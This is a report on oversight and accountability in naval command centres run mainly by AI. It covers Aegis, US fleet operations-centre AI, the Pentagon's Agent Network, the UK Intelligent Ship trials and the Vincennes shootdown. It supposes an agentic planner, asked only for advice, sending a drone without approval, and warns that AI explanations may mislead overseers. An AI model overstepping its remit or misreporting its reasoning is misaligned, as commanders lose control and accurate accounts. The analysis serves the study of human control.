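# Naval command centres run mainly by AI: oversight and accountability

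## What does a naval command centre do, and what would it mean for AI to run one?

A naval command centre is the room or headquarters from which officers direct ships, aircraft and weapons. The people in it gather reports from sensors and other units, work out what is going on, decide what to do and send orders. Computers have helped with this work for decades. AI systems could do much more of it, to the point where they assemble a picture of the situation, draw up the plans and issue most of the orders while a few officers set aims and limits. No navy has fielded such a centre or publicly committed to one. Questions about who would supervise it and who would answer for its errors are therefore hypothetical, but the answers depend heavily on how naval command works now.

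### A ship's centre and a fleet's centre

The phrase "command centre" covers two different things. One is the combat information centre, a compartment inside a warship where the crew assembles sensor data and directs weapons. British and Commonwealth navies call it the operations room. It dates from the Second World War and was originally called "Radar Plot", according to CIC (1945), a US Navy periodical on the subject. The US Navy fitted such rooms across the fleet in 1943, after its analysts attributed many of the previous year's losses in the Solomon Islands to poor procedure and disorganisation.

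*Division Officer Training*, an undated US Navy course text for junior officers, says a command centre's primary mission is to collect, process, display, evaluate and pass on tactical information, and its secondary mission is to control operations. The equipment it describes is from an earlier generation, but the division of labour shows how many separate human judgements go into a single decision to fire.

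The work starts with building a picture of the surrounding area. Radar operators detect and track contacts, electronic warfare operators add the bearings of radar emissions they have intercepted, and sonar, lookouts, radio messages and intelligence reports all contribute. Watchstanders discard irrelevant information and correlate the rest, which includes working out which reports describe the same object. Then they try to identify each contact. A warship can send an aircraft a coded electronic challenge, and a friendly military transponder will reply. A reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is hard to interpret. *Division Officer Training* lists a neutral aircraft, a hostile one and a friendly one with a broken transponder as possible explanations.

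Before the watch begins, officers set the sensors and weapons for the threat they expect and decide which radars and radios the ship may use. If a threat appears, the tactical action officer evaluates it and decides how to defend the ship. The captain appoints this officer in writing and usually delegates to them the authority to release weapons. A weapons coordinator passes the engagement order to the gun or missile teams. The watch then reports strike results and any damage to friendly forces, and the watch officer signs a chronological log to certify that its entries are true.

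Even in this small room, the captain has never had to approve every order. The United States Fleet's *Radar Bulletin No. 6 (RADSIX) CIC Manual*, from the Second World War, says that when the combat information centre has the best information and the ship must act instantly, the captain should issue general directives so that the officers in the centre can give the control orders themselves.

The other kind of command centre is the maritime operations centre (MOC), a fleet headquarters that plans and directs the operations of many ships and aircraft. U.S. 2nd Fleet, which covers the Atlantic, commands its assigned forces from one. *Moving Forward*, a history published by the naval-affairs forum CIMSEC, traces MOC doctrine to publications between 2006 and 2008. The U.S. Naval War College's *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025) describes the MOC as a way of organising a staff. The directorates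 for intelligence, operations, logistics and so on lend people to standing teams, some of which keep watch around the clock, and to boards and working groups that bring together several directorates. These include a board for targeting and a working group for rules of engagement.

A maritime operations centre (MOC) does roughly the same work as a ship's centre, but over a longer timescale. Its staff maintain a common operational picture, a single display that several commands share. Identification at this level means working out which enemy forces matter and what they are likely to do, more than identifying individual radar contacts. Planning takes up far more of the effort than it does on a ship. A current operations cell deals with "what is", a future operations cell with "what if" and a future plans cell with "what's next". The planners analyse the mission, develop several courses of action,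 war-game them, compare them for the commander's decision, write the directive and hand it over to the people who will execute it.

Targeting means selecting and ranking targets and matching a response to each. The centre sends orders as full operation orders, as shorter "fragmentary" orders that amend them, and in a daily message of intentions. To assess results, the staff use measures of performance, which show whether forces carried out their tasks, and measures of effectiveness, which show whether the situation has changed. A fleet can carry out its tasks well while the war goes badly.

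The division between headquarters that plan and ships that shoot is becoming less clear. CIMSEC's *Bringing Back the Fleet?*, a review of US Navy doctrine on fleet warfare, places the numbered fleets at the top of the tactical level, with some fleet staffs also doing the operational-level work of running a wider campaign at sea. Smith, a US Navy lieutenant, goes further in *MOC Intelligence Professionals Enable Decision Advantage for the High-End Fight* (2025), arguing that the MOC must become the fleet commander's "primary warfighting platform" because officers' decisions there are now integral to firing weapons at long range.

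### Command, control and orders given in advance

Military doctrine distinguishes command from control. The U.S. Naval War College defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Control is authority over part of what subordinate or other organisations do, and it may be less than full command. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine that divides command into five elements. A commander holds three of them (responsibility, authority and accountability) and carries out the other two (decision-making and leadership). In the same doctrine, control concerns implementing orders and directives.

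Software can take over much of control and some of the decision-making that belongs to command. It is much harder to see how it could hold accountability or authority. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences, and a navy cannot court-martial a program. An officer can configure a system to send orders, but crews obey those orders because they carry a commander's authority. A centre that AI "runs" would therefore still have a human commander, at least formally, but more would happen in that commander's name without a person reviewing it first.

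Commanders already govern many decisions they never see, mainly through commander's intent and rules of engagement. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired outcome, within which subordinates decide for themselves. It makes possible what Western armed forces call mission command, a practice dating back to the Prussian army in which the superior says what to achieve and the subordinate works out how. Rules of engagement are orders that limit how subordinates may pursue that outcome, by specifying when, where and against whom forces may begin or continue to fight.

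Both instruments depend on how the reader interprets them. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Admiral Nimitz told his commanders to follow "the principle of calculated risk". They were to avoid exposing their ships to a superior enemy without a good prospect of inflicting greater damage. The War College faculty hold this up as a model of useful guidance, but Nimitz did not give a number for how good the prospect had to be. He left that to admirals who had spent their careers in the same navy.

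### Command by negation

The US Navy takes delegation further with command by negation, under which subordinates act on their own initiative unless a superior forbids it, and report what they are doing. Allied navies call it command by veto. An officer may announce an intended action with the abbreviation UNODIR, "unless otherwise directed", and then go ahead if no reply comes. In a group of warships, the officer in tactical command hands air defence, anti-submarine warfare and other functions to separate warfare commanders, who must act without delay and keep their superior informed.

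Captains had long run single ships this way, since they could see and talk to their own staff. In fleet battles, however, one commander had coordinated the ships centrally for centuries. By the 1970s and 1980s, central control was no longer working well. Radar aircraft, seabed listening arrays and satellites threatened to give the officer in tactical command more data than one person could handle, and engagements moved faster. Better communications also made looser control practical. The US Navy responded by letting subordinates act first. The US Naval War College describes the underlying problem as one of span of control, in which each additional unit under a commander adds decisions and slows reactions. Delegation also helps when an enemy jams the radio links, because ships that don't need permission can carry on.

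Hepworth and colleagues make much the same case for machines. They argue that an adversary can cut the link a person needs to intervene continuously, and that waiting for a person loses the speed that made automation attractive. They propose "meaningful human command", in which an autonomous system acts within a human commander's intent, as a subordinate would.

Command by negation is the closest human precedent for strategic oversight, in which humans control aims, rules, limits and suspension but do not approve each action. But navies designed it for people, and it depends on things that people have.

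Shared training is one of them. A warfare commander and their superior have attended the same schools and served in similar ships, so the superior can predict fairly well how the commander will read an ambiguous phrase. Hepworth and colleagues use ratings from earlier work to tabulate whether each principle of mission command applies to machines. Mutual trust is rated "No". A commander can build up confidence in a machine that performs reliably, but trust in the doctrinal sense is mutual. Shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative are all rated "Yes and No". Risk acceptance is rated "Yes" because machines can quantify a risk and choose a course of action. This looks too generous, since calculating a risk is different from accepting it, and in the War College's account the commander alone determines how and where to accept risk.

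A superior can also question a human subordinate. If a report sounds odd, an admiral can call the ship, ask why, and judge the person as well as the answer. Software with a language interface will also produce answers, but a fluent explanation may not describe the computation that led to the order. The admiral may then feel reassured without having learned why the order was given.

Officers can also be punished. The prospect of losing a command gives an officer a reason to respect a superior's intent when nobody is watching, and others can hold the officer to account afterwards. A navy can switch off or retrain a model, which may well fix the fault but doesn't hold anyone accountable for it.

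Under command by negation, a superior's silence counts as consent, which is reasonable if the superior has heard the report and had a chance to object. That is plausible when a handful of warfare commanders report at human speed, but it would be much less plausible if software issued orders by the hundred. The practice has known weaknesses even among people. Senior officers with a rich stream of data are tempted to meddle, and an action that makes tactical sense to a ship's captain can escalate a crisis that the captain sees only part of.

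### Dividing the work between people and AI

A person is "in the loop" if an action needs their approval before it happens, and "on the loop" if they watch and can stop the action. Both terms describe when the person can act, but not how much they know or how much time they have.

Decision-support systems also differ from agentic AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes decision-support systems as model-based platforms that process data to assist decision-makers. Such systems have existed since the 1970s. The paper places them on the observe–orient–decide–act loop, a model of decision-making from the American colonel John Boyd. The software turns raw intelligence into a coherent picture, then generates and ranks options, and a person gives the order. Agentic AI pursues an assigned goal through many steps and chooses its own tools and sources. The two can overlap.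 For example, an officer might ask an agentic planner only for advice, and the planner might send a drone to look at a contact so that it can advise better. It would then have used the fleet's forces, and perhaps given away their position.

Wood and colleagues distinguish decision support from autonomous weapons, which the US Department of Defense defines as weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A command centre run by AI would not fit neatly into either category. It would issue orders rather than only support decisions, but a human crew might receive those orders and fire any missile.

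Navies could divide the six functions of a command centre between people and AI in at least three ways.

| Function | AI advises | AI acts after approval | AI acts unless stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the picture | AI merges data; watchstanders keep the plot | AI keeps the plot; an officer approves major changes | AI keeps the plot; an officer may correct it |
| Identifying contacts | AI suggests an identity; an officer assigns it | AI proposes a label; it takes effect once an officer confirms | AI assigns the label; an officer may reverse it |
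| Planning | AI drafts options; the staff write the plan | AI writes the plan; the commander approves it | AI writes and revises the plan; the commander may reject it |
| Matching weapons to targets | AI ranks pairings; an officer chooses | AI chooses; an officer approves each pairing | AI chooses within set rules; an officer may veto |
| Issuing orders | An officer gives the order | AI sends the order once an officer approves | AI sends the order and reports it; an officer may cancel |
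| Assessing results | AI compiles indicators; the staff judge them | AI judges and proposes the next step; the commander approves | AI judges and starts the next step; the commander may halt it |

In practice, the three arrangements differ least in how they build the picture. Nobody can approve every track in a crowded sea, so software would do most of the merging in all three. An officer who later approves an attack relies on that merging, even if nobody has checked it.

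Identification matters more than its place in the table suggests, because under rules of engagement, what a crew may do about a contact depends on how it is labelled. If a system marks a silent aircraft as hostile, the aircraft may become a lawful target under those rules before anyone has discussed firing. A navy that automated only identification, and kept people in charge of weapons, would still have given the system part of the decision to shoot.

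An AI that only advises on planning can have more influence than it appears to, because a commander who picks from three machine-written courses of action will probably not pick a fourth that nobody drew up. If AI may also revise the plan unless stopped, the commander's original approval covers less of the operation with each revision. Matching weapons to targets raises a similar problem in a fleet headquarters, where a board now meets to argue over the target list. If AI did the matching, the board would set limits beforehand, and a calculation would replace the argument over particular targets.

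The row for issuing orders matters most, because everything above it can remain a suggestion until a person or an AI sends an order. Assessment then determines whether anyone learns that the order was a mistake. If the same system acts and assesses the results, the officers who are supposed to stop it will be relying on its own account of its performance, unless other people collect evidence separately.

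In this report, a command centre is AI-run when AI systems assemble the picture, plan and issue most orders, while humans set aims and limits and may intervene. Such a centre falls in the right-hand column for most functions, and above all for issuing orders. A centre where AI drafts everything but an officer must approve each order is not AI-run, even if the officer rarely changes the drafts.

Whether AI runs a command centre is a matter of degree. Hepworth and colleagues describe autonomy as a spectrum, and a whole command centre involves several spectra at once. A navy might let AI route supply ships and set search patterns unless a person intervenes, but require human approval for every use of a weapon. Such a centre would be AI-run by number of orders but not by their consequences. Control also depends on the time allowed. An officer who has an hour and a competent staff to decide whether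 to veto an order has more real control than one who has three seconds to press "approve", although only the second is in the loop. A claim that a centre is or is not AI-run is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the function, the kind of order and the time allowed.

The argument that command centres need AI for its speed is strongest for a warship under missile attack. The crew may have seconds to respond, there are few sensible responses, and the attacker has already started the fight. Navies have long automated parts of this defence, in shipboard systems such as Aegis, though a mistake can still be dreadful if the contact turns out to be an airliner. The argument is weaker for a fleet headquarters, which chooses whom to attack and whether to attack at all. It often has hours or days to decide, and an error there could start or widen a war. Speed can still matter there, since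 some targets at sea are fleeting, and the U.S. Naval War College has a category for those that need an immediate response.

Command by negation already reflects this difference. The warfare commanders may act on their own against threats to the force, but the officer in tactical command keeps close control of power projection, including strikes on targets ashore. An AI-run operations centre that chose its own targets for such strikes would have a freedom that the US Navy does not ordinarily give its warfare commanders.

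## How much of naval command is already automated?

Since the 1980s, some warships have carried software that can launch missiles without a fresh order from the crew. Fleet headquarters have automated much less. Most of the command AI that the US and British armed forces are developing sorts data and suggests options, and the officials promoting it insist that commanders will still decide. The programmes range from equipment in daily use to plans on paper.

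### Aegis and rules set in advance

Aegis is the combat system on the US Navy's destroyers and cruisers and on some allied warships. It entered service in 1983 on the cruiser USS Ticonderoga. Its radar finds and follows contacts automatically, and its computers evaluate them, assign missiles and manage the engagement.

The crew controls much of this automation through if-then rules that they enter beforehand, known as doctrine statements. The "if" part lists measurable properties of a contact, such as its speed, height, distance, heading and response to an electronic challenge. The "then" part specifies what the system should do, which may be to label the contact or to start an engagement. A captain who expects sea-skimming missiles from the north might activate a statement covering fast, low contacts that approach from that side and do not answer the challenge.

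What Aegis does next depends on its mode. In the most manual mode, operators work through the engagement themselves. In the semi-automatic modes, the system does more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. In the most automatic mode, Auto-Special, if a contact matches an active statement, Aegis engages it without a further order. The crew are then "on the loop", meaning they can call a halt but may have only seconds to do so. A separate switch can block launches altogether.

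Aegis is rule-based automation, not agentic AI. It compares a contact with conditions that people wrote, and an investigator can check afterwards which condition the contact met. It doesn't set the ship's goals, look for new sources of information or devise new ways to defend the ship. An agentic system told to "protect the convoy" would have to work out what counts as a threat and which steps to take. Aegis shows that navies will let a machine start an engagement when the task is narrow and time is short, but it is much weaker evidence that they would let one plan a campaign.

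The rules in an Aegis doctrine statement reflect the captain's judgement, so the statement resembles a very literal order given in advance. A human subordinate might notice that a contact fits the wording of an order but not its purpose, whereas Aegis can only apply the conditions somebody entered to the measurements it has.

### AI in the US Navy's maritime operations centres

The US Navy wants AI in all ten of its fleet maritime operations centres (MOCs). Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza commands Naval Information Forces, which trains and equips them. At a conference in San Diego in February 2026, he described a watch floor where the commander would see sensor data, open-source intelligence and social media combined on one display. AI tools could also predict an adversary's actions, suggest options and recommend which weapon to use against which target, according to MeriTalk's *Navy targets full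 certification of fleet MOCs by 2027* (2026). Vernazza said this was "not about replacing the commander", who would still make the "tough strategic decisions".

That would leave people with the final decision on strategy, but his phrase doesn't specify who makes the smaller decisions beneath it. Recommending which weapon to use on which target is hardly strategic, and a fleet at war would need a great many such recommendations.

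Most of Vernazza's description concerned the future. At the same conference, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, said he was "not satisfied with where we are in the AI journey". FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) reported that the Navy was piloting AI tools for decision support, monitoring activity at sea and managing "kill webs", the networks that connect sensors to weapons. By April, according to GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy's Push for Resilient, AI-Enabled Command Centers* (2026), Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner was telling reporters that the centres were already using AI in three areas, including making sense of large amounts of data and generating possible courses of action.

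The third was "machine-level autonomy", meaning data exchanges between machines that allow rapid, automated sequences of events. This one matters most for oversight and is the vaguest. It could mean that one database updates another, or that a sensor report sets off a chain of instructions to aircraft and ships. BryerJoyner didn't distinguish between the two in her remarks, and she called for more precision in how people talk about AI in the centres. "Active" may also include the pilot projects that the Navy was running in February.

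The Navy plans to include some of this in an updated manual for the centres, which Vernazza said in February would appear during 2026. The manual would standardise the centres' work and introduce AI for prediction and administration. Vernazza was fairly tentative about planning, where he said there was "probably some AI to be done" (GovCIO Media, *Navy to Codify Data-Driven Warfare in Upcoming MOC Manual*).

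The Navy also aims to certify all ten centres by 2027. *NAVIFOR Showcases Information Warfare Dominance at AFCEA WEST 2026* (Rodriguez, 2026), the Navy's own account of the conference, repeats this goal. Certification here means that a centre meets common standards for equipment, procedures and training, not that an AI system has official approval.

Software in these centres may also change after delivery. In remarks reported by FedTech in February 2026, John Phelan, then Navy Secretary, said the Navy was deploying a data collection kit so that ships could retrain AI models during operations. A doctrine statement stays the same until someone edits it, but if a model changes during a deployment, an officer's experience of how it behaved last month becomes a less reliable guide.

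### The Pentagon's Agent Network

Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026, is closer to agentic AI. It serves the joint commands above the fleets and isn't specifically naval. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads it with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Its contractors include Palantir, which supplies the software behind the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, and the newer company Lumbra.

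The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander "within seconds". It adds that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

A lot depends on what "select" means. If agents search thousands of reports and present four possible targets, they have already discarded everything else. As with machine-written courses of action, the commander can't consider a target, or a reason not to attack one, that the agents didn't present.

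Officials have also described the human role in more than one way. MeriTalk reported that the department wanted to keep humans "in supervisory roles" as agents helped with complex decisions, starting with military decision-making and predictive targeting. Supervising a process could mean much less than making every decision in it. In their public statements, officials don't specify which steps an agent may take before a person sees the result.

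The Pentagon has launched Agent Network, though commanders may not have a finished product yet. CDAO's *Organization* page describes a phased approach that starts with a framework for agents and puts the first targeting agents into use within the first year.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that language models can perform only a limited amount of computation for each word fragment they produce, and so will produce made-up answers on sufficiently complex tasks. This argument is weaker against a whole agent system than against a single model answer, because agents can work through many steps and pass calculations to ordinary software. It is still a reason to check which parts of a targeting option come from a calculation and which are a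 model's plausible-sounding guesses.

In the same article, a defence intelligence security official outside the programme raised a more practical worry. Many Pentagon offices are letting people build their own agents, and the official said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. One official's opinion doesn't establish that Agent Network itself is out of control, but any command centre would face the same difficulty if its staff could create agents faster than anyone could review them.

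### What happened aboard the "Intelligent Ship"

The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has tried something more ambitious than either American programme, although only in simulation. In its Intelligent Ship project, Dstl studied how several AI agents and a small command team might work together. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes agents that together covered most of the work of a ship's command team.

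One agent, KNOT, converted written naval orders into a form that other agents could query, and could also generate new orders. GALILEO broke a mission into tasks and allocated them. AFPO, a planning agent, tested courses of action, monitored events and replanned if the current plan was drifting from the mission's aims. RED MIRROR predicted enemy behaviour. Other agents handled navigation, engines and damage control. SYCOIEA assessed threats and recommended responses, which an operator could accept or veto depending on the level of automation. CIAO arbitrated when agents gave conflicting advice.

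Dstl tested the agents in a simulated operations room. In the scenario, a hostile state was blockading a strait and a British carrier group had to reopen it. The researchers used data on the English Channel for the strait. The Intelligent Ship went ahead to gather information. Experienced officers played five roles, including commanding officer and air-warfare officer, and each used between one and three agents. In the final evaluation, the team compared agents working separately with agents that exchanged information over a network.

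When the agents were networked, the officers felt less rushed and possibly less mentally strained, but their situational awareness fell in the planning and transit parts of the scenario. They were also less willing to trust the automation.

Together, these findings count against the hope that automation will free officers to supervise. By delegating the planning, the officers may have missed the understanding they would have gained by doing it themselves. But the experiment can't establish this, because it had only five runs, few operators and little time for training, and the order of the runs or details of the scenario might explain the result. Cooke and Tate call the findings "indicative", which seems right.

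According to less formal observations from early trials, officers used voice communication to reassure themselves that the system was doing what they had asked, because many automated processes gave little confirmation. The contractor then built a monitoring dashboard, but the servers couldn't run it alongside the agents in the final evaluation. The system also had no central manager for the mission, so some agents inferred the mission's priorities from the command aim or the state of damage. In a crewed operations room, an officer can ask the captain about priorities.

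The agents worked with clean simulated data, and Dstl had not yet examined security or safety approval in detail. A later phase redesigned the team around air defence and paid more attention to the human roles. Tate and Cooke, in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, say the project aimed throughout to improve military decisions, not to pursue full autonomy or smaller crews for their own sake. They propose that the level of automation could change with workload, threat and trust, under a clear policy so that operators always know what they are responsible for.

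Tate and Cooke also envisage a software "manager" that might distribute tasks between people and agents. This goes further than automating a task, because software would help decide which tasks people keep. Arbitration between agents has a similar effect on a smaller scale. If two navigation agents disagree, an officer who sees the disagreement may realise that something is wrong, but an arbitrator could resolve it before the officer notices. They want arbitration to be explainable, which would help if the explanation included the rejected advice.

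### Portable centres for hunting mines

The Royal Navy has ordered portable command centres for a more limited job, coordinating uncrewed minehunting craft on and below the surface. Thales, a French defence company, won a £10 million contract to supply them. Baird Maritime's *UK awards £10m contract to Thales for autonomous minehunting centres* reports that the first two will come in shipping containers. The programme could eventually be worth £100 million.

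Staff plan and run the operation with mission software, and AI filters sensor data so that operators can detect and classify underwater threats faster. The craft they send out may navigate on their own, but the phrase "autonomous command centre" overstates how much of the work inside the centre is automated.

Minehunting is a sensible place to start automating. A false alarm wastes time, but staff can usually send a craft back for another look before anyone acts. Filtering out a real mine is more serious, because the next ship through may hit it. A navy wouldn't learn much from success at minehunting about using similar software to identify aircraft or choose targets in a port.

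### New commands for uncrewed forces

The United States is also creating organisations to prepare its forces for large numbers of uncrewed vehicles. The Navy established its Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center in Virginia on 24 September 2026, according to Seapower's *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center* (2026). Its staff will test equipment, develop tactics and train sailors. The centre is an administrative command and won't direct the fleet's uncrewed craft. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center* says existing units will keep their own commanders and responsibilities.

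The centre could still greatly influence who controls what. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat* that it will help write concepts that guide how commanders plan missions and set the limits within which autonomous systems operate. These limits will matter most when a craft loses contact with its supervisor, because instructions the Navy wrote months earlier may then be the only human control left.

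A proposed Autonomous Warfare Command would be much larger. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, and a team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. It would bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained, gives the following deadlines:

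| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on robotics careers |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if legislation doesn't arrive. The mission the memo describes as approved is mainly to integrate forces and industry to build and sustain uncrewed systems. People would command autonomous forces from the headquarters, much as people at an air force headquarters command aircraft. The memo doesn't propose that AI run the headquarters.

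### How far is this from an AI-run centre?

None of these programmes would turn a fleet headquarters into an AI-run command centre in the sense used here. They fall furthest short in issuing orders. Officials say AI in the MOCs and Agent Network provides information and recommendations, and people decide. Aegis can start an engagement by itself, but under rules its crew sets for defending against particular threats. The Intelligent Ship's agents could generate plans and written orders, but only in a simulated ship with officers at the controls.

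The public evidence shows fairly clearly that automation is well established in tracking contacts and close defence, that AI for merging information and drafting options has reached trials and some operational use, and that AI issuing most of a fleet's orders remains hypothetical. The American and British examples above don't show what China or other countries may have built, and navies keep some of their work secret.

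The distance is partly technical and partly a matter of permission. Even in a laboratory, the British agents had trouble with faults, mismatched data formats and missing information. But once software can write an acceptable order, a navy could change a setting so that the order goes out unless somebody vetoes it. This might take little programming, but it would greatly change the human role. SYCOIEA already had modes in which a recommendation went ahead unless the operator vetoed it, instead of waiting for the operator to accept it.

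### The case for going further

Advocates of more automation cite speed first. Vernazza expects conflict to move "at machine speeds". Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, argue that American planning still resembles the staff system of Napoleon's time and that plans take two years to write. They want teams of AI agents to test plans in thousands of overnight simulations and revise them as circumstances change. They compare this to getting three chess moves for each of the opponent's, and they envisage people moving from in the loop to on the loop.

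They work for Scale AI, which is building such systems for the Pentagon, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They may still be right about slow planning. Their comparison with chess is generous, though, because both chess players can see the whole board. A fleet that acts three times as often on a mistaken picture could make its mistake worse before anyone notices.

Vice Admiral Karl Thomas, then the Navy's intelligence chief, made a related argument about the volume of data. He said that far more information now flows into the maritime operations centres than in the past, and that the speed and complexity of a fight would depend on synthesising it. DefenseScoop's *Updated information environment blueprint helping Navy architect maritime operations centers* (2025) quotes him describing the centres as places that also "generate orders to the fleet". Phelan went further, saying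 that the complexity of the battlespace "exceeds human cognition alone". This is a strong argument for using software to merge and filter reports, but it doesn't show that software should give the orders.

Fleets are also spreading out. Long-range weapons make it dangerous to keep ships close together, so a headquarters has to coordinate forces over a wide area, as ExecutiveBiz explains in an article promoting a naval conference. Captain Christi Montgomery of Naval Information Forces says a viable decision has to fit together combat, fuel, weather, supplies and people, and she sees AI as the "layer of orchestration" that shows how they interact. A staff might well miss a fuel shortage that makes an otherwise good plan impossible. Finding the shortage is a good use for AI, even if the staff still decide which ship goes without fuel.

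Another reason to let machines act within a commander's intent, according to Hepworth and colleagues, is that communications can be lost. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* makes this case through its author's experiment, a set of AI agents in a basement that search for underpriced computer hardware around the clock. The author calls it a hobby, but thinks the armed forces should organise agents under commanders in the same way, test them on real missions and make humans responsible for every risk.

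The author's own evidence on AI performance suggests that buying hardware does not mean AI can command a fleet in combat. One advanced model completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a task that takes ten seconds. Human performance is also uneven, but commanders have a lot of experience with how it varies.

The risk of losing communications is also a better argument for autonomy at the edge of the fleet than at its centre. Jamming that cuts off an admiral from a ship will usually cut off an AI at the admiral's headquarters too, so the ship needs a capable crew or capable software on board, with clear limits on what either may do alone. The US Navy's plans partly reflect this. BryerJoyner wants computing power and data to remain available locally when satellite links fail, and Montgomery describes MOCs small enough to pack into a few cases and fly to wherever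 a commander needs one.

The requirements at sea can sound more modest. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick says a ship's second-in-command would want to know whether the system will work when the satellite link drops, and whether sailors will trust it enough to use it while still thinking for themselves. Navies have decades of experience with a version of the second question from using Aegis, including some serious incidents.

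## What do past command errors at sea show about machines, crews and blame?

In the best documented of these incidents, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Investigators could compare what the ship's computers recorded with what its crew believed, almost second by second. Later inquiries have covered a destroyer's collision in 2017, a US cruiser that shot down a US fighter in 2024, and targeting errors ashore in which software played a larger part.

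None of the command centres in these cases was run by AI, so the cases can't show how often such a centre would make mistakes, or what new mistakes it might make. They are also a biased sample, because armed forces investigate disasters but seldom write up the times when an officer noticed an error and held fire. The cases are better evidence of how errors pass between machines and people, and of who is held responsible afterwards.

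### USS Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civil airport. The Airbus was bound for Dubai and 27 minutes late. The cruiser's radar picked it up at once, 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later, Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

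The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) presents the official inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, along with his superiors' comments. His team had tapes from the ship's radar and command computers, which showed the airliner inside its assigned corridor, sending a civilian transponder code and climbing continuously until the missiles hit, although many of the crew remembered something different.

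| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 feet |
| 20 | About 10,000 | Altitude decreasing |
| 15 | About 11,000 | 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 | Hearing that the aircraft had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 (first missile launched) | 12,950 | 7,800 feet |

The figure of 7,800 feet came up in several recollections. Fogarty traced one of them to a sailor who had seen that number 33 seconds after the first missile struck, when the aircraft was falling into the sea, but misremembered the timing.

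Faulty memory doesn't fully explain the reports of a descent, because crew members were making them before the captain fired. The trouble had started a few minutes earlier, when an operator misidentified the aircraft. He was using a device that queried transponders within a set area, which he had to move by hand to follow an aircraft. The area stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds because he didn't move it. A military aircraft on the ground there may have replied, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The operator saw a code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced an F-14. The ship's command system never attached that code to the airliner.

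The tactical information coordinator, whose job included passing track data to the officers, then began reporting over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending. His own console would have shown it climbing. He was sure an F-14 was attacking and feared that the officers were too absorbed in the gunboats to notice, and by the end he was shouting. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they expect. Fogarty also allowed for simpler explanations. The coordinator may have read out the falling range and listeners took it for altitude, or he may have mixed up the two numbers himself.

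The air-warfare officer beside Captain Will Rogers passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment around the room. The large screens he was watching couldn't display altitude in real time. According to General George Crist, who led US Central Command, Rogers also used command by negation to run his centre. This made him depend even more on what his air-warfare officer told him.

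The right information was available in the room throughout. Sailors broadcasting radio warnings to the aircraft read out its altitude as it climbed from 4,000 feet to 10,000 in about three minutes. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, two crew members recognised the aircraft as a regular airline service, and the captain judged it no threat to his ship.

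Rogers consulted his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from another ship. He told Less that he intended to fire on an F-14 if it came within 20 miles. Less agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Less had no usable live data link, so he couldn't check the identification and relied on the account from Rogers's ship. When the aircraft came within 20 miles, Rogers held his fire because it was giving off no fighter radar signals. He decided to shoot about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

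Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. This finding is the strongest evidence in these cases for giving machines more of the work, because software that read the altitude directly would not have depended on anyone hearing a sailor's shouted report correctly.

An automated system would still have needed to identify the aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in the U.S. Department of Defense report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. He also doubted that the F-14 label had made much difference. Without it, the airliner would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An operator had assigned that default label under a standing rule as the airliner left the coast. Crist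 disagreed in part, and thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe had an institutional interest in playing down the crew's errors, but his argument is also a problem for advocates of automation, because a system that inherited the same default label could have shot down the airliner even with its altitude correctly displayed.

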